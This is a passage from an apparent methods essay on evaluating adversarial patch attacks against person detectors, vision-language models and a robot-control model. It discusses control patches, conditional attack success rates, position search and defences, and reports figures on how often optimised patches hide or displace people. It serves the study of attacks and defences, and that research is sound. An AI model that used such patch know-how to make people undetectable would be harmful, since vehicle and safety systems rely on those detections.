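The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. Liang and colleagues report a cASR of 100% for the detector YOLO11s on a set of 41 photographs, which would give a standard error of zero. A common rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on the rate of an event that never occurred in n trials at 3/n. By that rule, even if all 41 photographs were gray survivors, the true cASR could be as low as about 93%. The standard error also does not include variation between patches. Running the optimiser again would produce a different patch, which might be stronger or weaker.

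### Eleven models behind the same gray square

Liang and colleagues introduced cASR in October 2026 to compare six object detectors with five compact vision-language models. Of the detectors, YOLO11s, YOLO26s and RT-DETRv2 recognize a fixed list of classes, while YOLO-World and two sizes of Grounding DINO look for objects that match a text description.

They optimised a separate patch for each model on 1,324 photographs of one person each. They then tested it on 331 new photographs from the same sources and on 999 street scenes taken from a moving vehicle, from the Waymo Open Dataset. The patch was a square at the centre of the person, with sides half as long as the shorter side of the person's box. For a box 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, the patch is 50 by 50 pixels and covers 12.5% of the box. They added all the patches digitally, so the results don't show how printed ones would perform.

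A model succeeds if any box it reports has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the person's true box. Liang and colleagues divide failures into three kinds. In an omission, the model produces no valid box. In a substitution, it produces a box that has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the patch. Every other failure is a displacement. The table gives each kind as a percentage of the model's gray survivors.

| Model | cASR | Omission | Substitution | Displacement | Waymo cASR | Waymo omission |
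|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 78.3 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 86.1 | 81.5 |
| YOLO26s | 65.3 | 62.2 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 38.7 | 31.0 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 61.9 | 53.5 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 80.4 | 61.2 |
| YOLO-World | 18.2 | 15.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | 63.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 | 62.1 | 8.8 |
| Grounding DINO Base | 54.9 | 29.9 | 10.7 | 14.3 | 40.2 | 1.4 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
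| InternVL3-2B | 57.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 35.4 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 | 39.7 | 0.0 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 0.0 |

On the new photographs from familiar sources, cASR ranges from 18.2% to 78.3% for detectors and from 9.2% to 57.7% for vision-language models. These ranges overlap, so replacing a detector with a vision-language model does not necessarily make a system safer. Some of the smaller differences mean little. For example, PaliGemma's cASR of 55.2% has a standard error of about 2.8 points and is only 0.3 points above that of Grounding DINO Base.

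Liang and colleagues link the kind of failure to the model's output format. InternVL3 and PaliGemma begin a box with a special token (a unit of text), and a patch that makes this token unlikely removes the whole box. The other three vision-language models write coordinates as ordinary text and nearly always produce a box, so the patch can only move it.

On the Waymo images, several models omitted fewer boxes and misplaced more. InternVL3's omissions fell from 56.7% to 4.6% of survivors, while its displacements rose from 1.0% to 29.5%. Liang and colleagues consider misplaced boxes more dangerous, because a system that receives no box can detect the failure. That is true if the image is known to contain a person, as every image in these tests does. But a surveillance camera would also get no box from an empty street, so a missing box would not necessarily indicate a failure.

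#### Changing the thresholds

"Displacement" can mean that a box misses the person entirely or that it frames most of them with an IoU of 0.49. When Liang and colleagues raised the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.9, Qwen3's cASR rose from 20.1% to 95.6%, still with no omissions. Many of the failing boxes must therefore have an IoU between 0.5 and 0.9, which is close enough for many purposes. PaliGemma's cASR rose only from 55.2% to 68.6%, and InternVL3's from 57.7% to 62.8%, because a missing box fails at every threshold.

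*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) takes the opposite approach and counts an attack as successful only if no predicted box overlaps the person at all, on the grounds that a car may still react to a partly detected pedestrian. This criterion would remove many displacements from the count. It would probably also lower the control failure rate, since a gray square often distorts a box without eliminating it.

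For detectors, cASR also depends on the confidence threshold. The next table gives cASR in percent at the lowest threshold tested, the usual one (0.5 for the first three detectors and 0.3 for the others) and the highest (0.7 and 0.4, respectively).

| Detector | Threshold 0.1 | Usual threshold | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 67.2 | 78.3 | 83.8 |
| YOLO26s | 40.7 | 65.3 | 67.9 |
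| RT-DETRv2 | 34.7 | 61.9 | 68.6 |
| YOLO-World | 11.1 | 18.2 | 23.1 |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | 4.5 | 63.6 | 81.2 |
| Grounding DINO Base | 3.6 | 54.9 | 77.4 |

At a threshold of 0.1, the patches against Grounding DINO almost never work, and both versions have a lower cASR than any vision-language model. The patches evidently lower the detector's confidence without removing the box. But a low threshold also lets through more false boxes, and any box that lands on the person counts as a success for the detector. Liang and colleagues don't report the number of false boxes, so the low cASR doesn't establish that 0.1 would be a practical threshold.

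Vision-language models have no such threshold, but the wording of the request has a similar effect. MiniCPM-V has the lowest cASR in the main comparison, 9.2%, but the same patch reached 42.7% when the request began with "Identify the person" instead of "Locate the person" and had other small changes. For LFM2.5, three alternative wordings lowered cASR from 14.3% to between 1.3% and 2.3%. A ranking based on one request per model could therefore change if the requests were reworded.

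### Tight boxes and missing failure rates

Raw ASR could penalise tight boxes, as Liang and colleagues argue. Suppose a person's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, a gray square covers the middle, and two models frame mainly the upper body. The first draws a tight box around the top 95 rows, which gives an IoU of 0.475 and counts as a failure. The second draws a looser box that extends 30 rows farther down and 5 pixels beyond the person on the other three sides, which gives an IoU of 0.57 and counts as a success.

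The argument is plausible, but testing it requires each model's gray failure rate and a measure of how tight its boxes are on clean images. The paper gives neither of these, nor raw ASR. It reports the number of gray survivors for only two models on Waymo, 305 for InternVL3 and 366 for MiniCPM-V. Liang and colleagues say their code and data are available online, so others may be able to calculate the rest.

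The published percentages allow a partial check, because each must be a whole number of failures divided by a whole number of survivors. For the 331 photographs from familiar sources, they fit these counts:

| Model | Found with no patch | Found behind gray | Control failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 323 | 268 | 19% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 298 | 295 | 11% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 319 | 324 | 2% |

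Gray therefore excludes many more images for Qwen3 than for the other two models. Qwen3's cASR of 20.1% corresponds to 54 failures among 268 survivors. It may also have failed under the adversarial patch on any number of the 63 images it missed behind gray, so its raw ASR lies between 16% and 35%. PaliGemma's lies between 54% and 56%. Conditioning on gray could therefore change Qwen3's score a lot, but it barely changes PaliGemma's. This doesn't show that tight boxes are the reason.

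Liang and colleagues apparently selected a new set of images that survived the gray control at each IoU threshold, since no whole number of failures out of 268 gives Qwen3's 95.6% at an IoU of 0.9. This makes cASR hard to compare across thresholds, because part of the rise from 20.1% to 95.6% may come from the change in images.

A model with a low cASR can still be poor at detecting people. MiniCPM-V's cASR on Waymo is 9.6%, among the lowest in the study, but it found only 366 of 999 people behind a plain gray square. Anyone could avoid detection 63% of the time with the square alone. Someone deciding whether to use the model needs that miss rate at least as much as its cASR.

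### Different survivors for each model

Two models can get different cASR scores even if the attack affects them equally, because cASR counts only the images in which each model still detects the person under the gray patch. Suppose a test has 50 easy images, on which the adversarial patch defeats either model 20% of the time, and 50 hard ones, on which it defeats either model 80% of the time. The first model detects the person under the gray patch in all 100 images. The attack succeeds on 10 easy images and 40 hard ones, so the model's cASR is 50%. The second model detects the person under the gray patch in all the easy images but only 10 of the hard ones. The attack succeeds on 10 easy images and 8 hard ones, or 18 out of 60, so its cASR is 30%. The second model looks more robust because the gray patch excluded most of its hard images from the score.

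The Waymo results are hard to compare because InternVL3 found only 27.6% of people in the clean images, while Qwen3 found 90.3%. The people still counted in InternVL3's score may be mostly the clearest pedestrians, which could help explain why its cASR was lower on Waymo (35.4%) than on the familiar sources (57.7%). The patch may also work less well on street scenes, and the published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

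A fairer comparison of two models uses only the images on which both succeed with the gray patch. McNemar's test can then compare the models using the images on which only one of them fails under its adversarial patch. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, describes using the test this way for two classifiers on the same data. With many models, though, the shared set can become small and easy. On Waymo, a set shared by all eleven models could contain at most 305 of the 999 images. It therefore helps to report each model's score on both the shared set and its own set of images that survive the gray patch, with the number of images in each.

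Selecting images by the control can also keep images on which the model fails without a patch. InternVL3 found people in about 276 of the clean Waymo images but in 305 with the gray patch, so at least 29 of those 305 are images on which it failed without a patch. Either the gray square somehow helped, or a small change in the image was enough to move a poor box over the IoU threshold.

Liang and colleagues write that conditioning on gray means no counted failure comes from the model's ordinary localisation errors, but these 29 images contradict that. If InternVL3 failed on all of them again under the adversarial patch, they would account for 9.5 points of its 35.4% cASR, even though the pattern might simply have failed to help. As with single objects, the remedy is to keep only images on which the model succeeds in both the clean and the control condition.

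### A second control on the gray survivors

Even that stricter selection leaves borderline images, which succeed behind gray but would fail with some other harmless patch. Suppose a detector always finds the person in 80 of 100 images. The other 20 are borderline, and any unoptimised patch hides a random half of them. Gray hides ten, leaving 90 survivors. A noise patch also hides ten people, but about five of them are among those the detector found behind gray. If the experimenter treated the noise patch as an attack, the scores would be:

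| Score | Noise patch treated as an attack |
|---|---|
| Raw ASR | 10% |
| ASR minus control failure rate | 0 points |
| Relative difference | 0% |
| cASR | 5.6% (5 of 90) |

The noise patch is no more harmful than the gray patch, yet its cASR is above zero because cASR excludes every image the model gets wrong with the gray patch. Switching to noise can therefore only add failures. The relative difference avoids this bias because the five images the model gets right only with noise offset the five it gets right only with gray.

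To measure this background rate, the experimenter can run a second unoptimised patch, such as noise, and score it on the gray survivors the same way as the adversarial patch. Neither patch was used to select the images, so the comparison is fair. In the example at the start, suppose noise hides six of the 60 gray survivors, or 10%. The adversarial patch hides 35, or 58.3%, which exceeds the background rate by 48.3 points. McNemar's test can compare the two patches on these 60 images. If noise hid 30 of the 60 instead, most of the apparent attack success could come from simply changing the patch.

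The second control can be a patch in a slightly different shade of gray, which shows how many images fail after a trivial change, or a patch of noise, which also shows the effect of adding texture.

*AgentHijack* (2026), which attacks programs that operate a computer by looking at the screen, tested random patches and harmless ones. The random patches did not reliably produce the text the attacker wanted, and the harmless ones did not trigger the attack. As in the toy-car test, control patches should rarely succeed when success requires one particular output. They may succeed much more often when a patch only has to hide a person, because every missed or badly placed box counts as a success.

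Liang and colleagues ran no second control, which matters most for their lowest scores. For LFM2.5, the adversarial patch itself gives a rough idea of the background rate. It broke only 1.3% of the gray survivors with one alternative wording of the request, so replacing gray with a busy pattern alone breaks few images for that model and wording. MiniCPM-V's cASR on the same photographs was at least 9.2% with every wording. Without a second control, there is no way to tell how much of that 9.2% any other patch would have produced.

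## When the control gives a wrong answer

The subtraction K − A underestimates the adversarial effect if the control patch does harm beyond occlusion, and overestimates it if the model has learned to cope with the control patch. The experimenter can't detect either error from the control reading alone and has to look for signs of it elsewhere in the data.

### Controls that do harm of their own

A picture of a robot gripper would be a very poor control for the robot-control model π0.5. In *Detect and Suppress*, π0.5 attempted ten simulated tasks while a patch appeared in the camera image n times, for 10 frames each time. The patch was therefore in view for 30 frames when n was 3 and 100 frames when n was 10. One patch came from an optimised attack called UADA, and the other was an unoptimised picture of a gripper. Without a patch, 54.4% of attempts succeeded. The table gives the success rates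 with each patch.

| Patch | 30 frames (n = 3) | 100 frames (n = 10) | Whole attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised (UADA) | 46.8% | 26.0% | 12.4% |
| Gripper picture | 30.4% | 4.4% | – |

With the gripper picture as the control, the adversarial effect would be −16.4 percentage points at n = 3 and −21.6 at n = 10, as if optimisation had made the patch less harmful. The picture did more harm in 100 frames than the UADA patch did when it stayed in view throughout. The model may have processed the picture as the robot's own gripper and so got the gripper's position wrong, but the paper does not test this. It also does not state whether the picture matched the UADA patch in size and position, so the figures don't show that pictures are generally more harmful than optimised patches.

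A clearly negative margin is easy to notice. If the gripper had done slightly less harm than UADA, the margin would have been small and positive, and the experimenter would probably have reported a weak attack.

An ordinary picture pasted into a scene can change a detector's output even when it covers none of the original objects. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut objects out of photographs and pasted them into other photographs. For 29 images, they moved the pasted object across the scene in steps of 5 pixels and compared the detector's boxes for the original objects with those from the unaltered image. With a fairly loose matching rule, the boxes changed at 20.6% of positions. Where the pasted object covered none of the original objects, the boxes still changed at 4.5%. Most, but not all, of the changes therefore involved some covering.

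Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several reasons why pasting an object into an image can change a detector's output. Pasting creates sharp edges that real scenes lack, and a detector uses image features from both inside and outside an object's box. Detectors also discard boxes that overlap a more confident one. If the pasted object lowers that box's confidence, a discarded box may reappear, and the change can spread to objects farther away. In one test, YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blanking everything except the cat corrected the label, but filling the area outside the box with random noise changed it to "dog", even though the noise covered no more of the cat.

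*Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) pastes cut-out hands into photographs of litter. It warns that each cut-out adds pixels, texture and edges while hiding part of the scene. A change in the result does not show which of these caused it, so the paper avoids attributing its results to the meaning of the hand alone.

#### Plain patches and missing pixels

A gray or black patch is not neutral either, because a model processes it as part of the image, not as missing pixels. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out increasing numbers of 16-by-16-pixel squares in photographs. The predictions of the classifier ResNet-50 drifted toward labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". They changed quickly even when the least important squares were blacked out first, so the loss of information can't be the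 main reason. Filling the squares with an average color, or with a random color for each pixel, had much the same effect.

A control patch is usually a single block, which looks less like a crossword than dozens of scattered squares do. Jain and colleagues also found a weaker bias with very large squares, so the problem is probably smaller in most patch tests. The colour can still matter for an individual image. Jain and colleagues tried eight fill colours with LIME, which ranks the parts of an image by importance by covering them in different combinations. For ResNet-50, the rankings from different colours agreed little better than random rankings would. Averaging over many images can hide such differences, so an experimenter with only one image should try several colours.

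When a control patch biases a classifier, many of the wrong labels describe the patch instead of the scene. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of small squares, showed much less of this bias, even when the squares were black.

#### What surrounds the object

A control patch that extends past the edge of an object also covers some of its surroundings, and changing the surroundings can affect detection. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) kept the objects in 4,952 photographs intact and replaced everything around them. Averaged over five detectors, including the recent YOLO26M and RF-DETR, the number of missed objects per image rose by 13% with a plain colour, 20% with a colour gradient and 32% with smooth noise. With the plain colour, one detector missed 3% fewer objects and another missed 43% more.

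A patch replaces far less of the background, so these figures are an extreme case. Zlotnikov and colleagues also found signs that the detectors often produced no candidate box at all, rather than one with low confidence. Lowering the detection threshold would not recover objects that have no candidate box.

A picture used as a control may also place something unusual next to the object. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared photographs of objects next to something typical, such as a skateboard with a person, and something untypical, such as a skateboard with a cat. Across five families of current models, scores were 5 to 11 percentage points lower for the untypical pairings. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not close, and more training data did not reduce it. The two kinds of pairing were shown in different photographs, so other differences between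 the photographs may have contributed to the gap.

The easiest test for a harmful control is to place it near the object without touching it. All three controls that Saha and colleagues put in the corner of their images passed this test. If a control lowers confidence from beside the object, the experimenter should choose another or report that loss separately. A large difference between controls' results is another sign of a harmful control. Gray, noise and a picture of the same size hide the same part of the object, so something other than occlusion must cause the difference.

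### Controls the model has learned to ignore

Training can cause the opposite error. In *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection*, Strack, Waseda and colleagues (2023) trained YOLOv5 on infrared photographs with random patches pasted in. Some patches had every pixel set to zero, some had inverted brightness and some were random noise. In one version of the defence, the model also learned to detect the patches as a separate class. The table gives AP for people, with a noise patch as the control and a patch made using Thys and colleagues' method as the attack.

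| Training | Clean | Noise | Adversarial | Clean − noise | Noise − adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| With random patches | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| With random patches as a class | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

In the ordinary model, the pattern accounts for 61% of the lost precision. In the model trained with random patches but no patch class, it accounts for 81%, although the attack does less harm than before. The share rises because noise does much less harm to a model that saw it throughout training. The remaining difference of 0.33 could come from the optimised pattern, or partly from the model's unfamiliarity with any texture it did not see in training. Testing a harmless but unfamiliar patch, such as a photograph of a rucksack, would help separate these two causes.

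Strack and colleagues also trained versions of the model on one type of patch at a time, each with the patch class. Under the noise control, AP was 0.81 after training on erased patches, 0.79 after inverted patches and 0.82 after noise. All three versions had apparently learned to find partly hidden people rather than simply memorising noise. Under the attack, though, the version trained on erased patches reached only 0.41, while the other two reached about 0.78. A high AP under the control therefore doesn't predict how well a model resists an attack.

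A control is suspect if it barely lowers confidence even when it covers much of the object, while an unfamiliar patch of the same size lowers it far more. The experimenter should check how the developers trained the model and include at least one control unlike anything used in training. Photographs of people behind real objects, such as bags or boxes, are another useful comparison. Gairola and colleagues list several popular training methods that paste objects into images or stitch images together, so the training images may have included hard edges too. In their tests on synthetic scenes, paste-based methods narrowed the gap in results between objects shown with typical neighbors and those shown with untypical ones.

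Knowing the direction of the error can make a result more convincing. Strack and colleagues also simulated HCB, an attack that uses warming and cooling pastes on clothing. In the model with a patch class, AP was 0.81 with noise and 0.76 with HCB. They concluded that HCB's remaining effect came mostly from hiding the body. The model's familiarity with noise would make the adversarial effect look too large, so the true effect is probably no larger than the measured difference of 0.05.

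A control can still give the right answer when the model ignores it. Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) tested compositional networks in *Robustness Out of the Box*. These networks recognise objects from their parts and include a separate model of what an occluder looks like. When the occluder model explains a region better than the object model does, the network leaves that region out of its decision. If the network leaves out both the control and the adversarial patch, both readings stay close to the clean one, and the small adversarial effect is correct.

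Defences that switch on when they detect an attack can bias the comparison between control and attack. The defence in *Detect and Suppress* suppresses part of π0.5's internal activity whenever a detector reports a patch. The detector reacted to every frame with an optimised patch or random noise, but to only 5.74% of frames with a white patch and 2.17% with a black one. With a white control, K would therefore be measured with the defence mostly off and A with it on. Leaving the defence on with no patch present also reduced success from 54.4% to 35.2%, and K − A would include such harm in the attack's effect. The experimenter should record how often the defence switches on in each condition and repeat all three conditions with it disabled.

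### Positions found by search

A gray patch is a control only if its position was not chosen to harm the model. In *PatchAttack*, Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) placed up to three gray rectangles on each of 1,000 images. A program learned where to put the rectangles and what shape to make them by trying thousands of arrangements per image and tracking the classifier's answers. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 0%, although the rectangles had no pattern and covered an average of 6.57% of the image.

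Choosing the colour as well reduced the covered area to 5.41%, and searched textures reduced it to 3.10%, so texture helped mostly by letting the attacker cover less. It helped much more when the attacker wanted one particular wrong label. On ResNet-50, searched rectangles of a single colour produced that label in 25.9% of images, compared with up to 100% for textured patches. Yang and colleagues explain that plain patches can remove information but can't add the information that points to another class. Still, 25.9% is far more than would be expected from a plain patch at an ordinary position.

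If the attacker has searched for the best position and the experimenter puts the control at a random one, K − A includes the benefit of the search. This benefit can be large. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* tested optimised patches at every second pixel, horizontally and vertically. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels changed ResNet-50's answer in 39% of images when placed at random, but in 84% of images it worked in at least one position.

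The same patch shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, or 0.2% of the image, still worked somewhere in 69% of images. (The paper gives the area as about 2%.) Such a figure needs a control because even rare failures add up over so many attempts. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the probability that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a patch had only a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding at each of 12,000 positions, it would have a 70% chance of succeeding at one or more of them. This is only an illustration, because it treats the positions as independent, and neighbouring positions give similar results. But the study did not test an unoptimised patch, and its comparisons with random and fixed positions use the same optimised patches. It therefore doesn't show how often a gray square would have succeeded somewhere, or how much a gray square would have lowered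 confidence at its worst position. The average fall there was 0.62 for the large optimised patch and 0.45 for the small one.

The study's method for choosing the patch's position makes occlusion an even more plausible explanation. It places the patch where a second model is most certain that it sees an object, on the reasoning that covering those pixels should hurt the classifier. This raised the large patch's success rate on ResNet-50 from 39% to 46%, but a gray square might benefit just as much from the same placement.

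The adversarial effect depends on where the patches are placed. In an invented example, the model's confidence with a gray patch is 0.85 at a random position, 0.55 at the most damaging position found for the adversarial patch, and 0.40 at the most damaging position found for gray. With the adversarial patch, confidence is 0.60 at a random position and 0.10 at its most damaging position.

| Gray patch | Adversarial patch | Difference | Meaning |
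|---|---|---|---|
| Random position | Random position | 0.25 | Effect of the pattern at an ordinary position |
| Random position | Its best position | 0.75 | Pattern and search combined |
| Adversarial patch's best position | Its best position | 0.45 | Effect of the pattern at a position chosen to suit it |
| Its own best position | Its best position | 0.30 | What the pattern adds for an attacker who can also search |

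For an attack that includes a search, the fairest comparison is with a control found by its own search, using the same patch size, permitted region and number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because the gray rectangles in *PatchAttack* used nearly 10,000 per image, while the textured patches needed only about 1,000. If the attacker picks one position for a whole set of images, both searches should use one part of the set, and the effects should be measured on another.

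Detectors also miss objects more often in some places than in others, even without a patch. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) inserted generated robots at random places on the road in street photographs. Grounding DINO's misses clustered in certain places, even though the inserted object was always a robot. An attacker who can choose where a person stands may be able to find such a place, so the clean condition needs to allow the same choice.

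Defences tested only at random positions can look stronger than they are. Cosgrove and colleagues trained the classifier VGG16 on adversarial patches placed at random. The Sparse-RS attack, which searches for both the pattern and the position, still fooled the model on 75.4% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 99.6% without that training.

### When hiding an object strengthens the pattern

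An adversarial pattern might not do the same harm to an object in full view, even though the occlusion effect and the adversarial effect always add up to the total drop in confidence. Suppose a detector can recognise a person from either the head or the legs. A board over the head does little harm on its own, as does a pattern that interferes only with the detection of legs, but the two together may cause the detector to miss the person.

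Something similar can happen just because confidence has a limited range. For example, a hypothetical detector might start with log-odds of 3 for a person, a confidence of 0.95. A plain board over part of the person lowers the log-odds by 2, and an adversarial pattern lowers them by another 2.

| | Person in full view | Person partly covered |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial pattern | 0.95 | 0.73 |
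| Adversarial pattern | 0.73 | 0.27 |

With the person in full view, the pattern lowers confidence by 0.22. With the person partly covered, it lowers confidence by 0.46. A control experiment compares only the two readings in the right-hand column and reports 0.46 as the adversarial effect. If the experimenter could measure all four cells, the interaction would be

(0.73 − 0.27) − (0.95 − 0.73) = 0.24

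The covering and the pattern cause this part of the loss together, so assigning it to either one is a matter of convention. Whether the data show an interaction can also depend on the scale. There is none in log-odds, because the pattern lowers the log-odds by 2 in both columns.

A patch on a person always covers part of them, so the experimenter cannot directly measure the pattern's effect on a person in full view. The experimenter can instead leave the patch in place and cover another part of the person with a plain strip. If the strip increases the difference between the control and adversarial readings, the pattern has more effect when more of the person is covered. The readings should stay well away from 0 and 1, and the experimenter should calculate the difference in log-odds as well as in confidence. If the pattern also works from beside the person, displaying it on a poster there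 gives a closer approximation to its effect on a person in full view.

The infrared results are a rough check on real data. Training on erased patches, which contain no texture, raised AP by 0.17 under noise and by 0.20 under the adversarial patch. If the pattern's effect had depended heavily on the person being hard to see, the second gain should have been much larger. The difference between the gains is smaller than the variation between repeated training runs, so there is no sign of a strong interaction. This is weak evidence, because AP is not confidence and the model had also learned to detect patches.

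### What beating a control does not prove

A positive K − A shows that the optimised pixels did more harm than the control's pixels, but not how they did it. The pattern might look like another object, pull the detector's boxes towards itself or disturb the features that normally identify a person. To investigate how the pattern works, an experimenter has to change something inside the model or test the pattern's parts separately.

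*Detect and Suppress* tried the first approach. It found an internal feature of π0.5 that became active when the UADA patch appeared, and suppressed that feature whenever its detector reported an attack. With the patch in view for 100 frames, success rose from 26.0% to 32.4%, recovering less than a quarter of the 28.4 points lost to the patch. Suppressing some randomly chosen features also helped, but less. With the patch always in view, suppression lowered success from 12.4% to 9.0%. The feature may contribute to the failures, but it can't fully explain them.

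Success against one model doesn't show that an attack works on another. Even when Sparse-RS optimised its patches separately for each model, it succeeded on 99.6% of images against ordinary VGG16 but only 18.0% against the compositional network. Without patches, the two models had nearly the same accuracy, 98.8% and 98.2%. To claim that an attack transfers, an experimenter has to run both the control and the adversarial patch on the second model.

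A digital test also gives little evidence of whether anyone could carry out the attack. On the ordinary infrared detector, the patch made by the method of Thys and colleagues lowered AP by 0.44 more than noise did. But Strack and colleagues say that its pattern is too complex to reproduce physically for an infrared camera, which mainly records heat. HCB, which is designed for real clothing, lowered AP by only 0.28 more than noise did. Both results came from simulated patches, so even the smaller figure may be too high for a person wearing the pastes outdoors.

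### Using several controls

Running several controls reduces many of these problems. Each control covers the same part of the object, and its content may do further harm. If the content never helps the model, the least harmful control sets an upper limit on the occlusion effect. The most harmful control shows how much damage a patch can do without an optimised pattern.

Suppose confidence is 0.90 on the clean image, 0.80 with a gray patch, 0.75 with a noise patch, 0.50 with an ordinary picture and 0.20 with the adversarial patch. Covering the object explains at most 0.10 of the total drop. A suitable ordinary picture lowers confidence by another 0.30, from 0.80 to 0.50, and the optimised pattern lowers it by 0.30 more than this strongest control. If only the gray control were reported, the adversarial effect would appear to be 0.60. Reporting only the picture control would leave out how little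 of the drop came from covering the object.

The strongest control therefore gives a cautious estimate of what optimisation adds, and the results from all the controls show how much that estimate depends on which control is used. Reporting them this way would have made the gripper result useful. A picture of a gripper that does more harm than the optimised patch is little evidence of whether the optimised pattern works, but it shows that an attacker could disrupt the robot without optimising anything.

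A control patch can help the model, which breaks the assumption that a control's harm is never negative. A model may also ignore a familiar gray square but not a real bag. With a gray patch, one model tested by Liang and colleagues detected some objects it had otherwise missed. At least one control should therefore be unfamiliar to the model. GREY++, the most harmful single color, can only be an extra comparison. At long range, fine noise adds little to a set of controls that already includes gray.

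Picking the strongest control after seeing the results introduces a small bias. If five controls are equally harmful and each average has a random error of 0.05, the lowest of the five will be about 0.06 too low on average. The experimenter can avoid this bias by choosing the strongest control on one set of images or recordings and measuring K on another.
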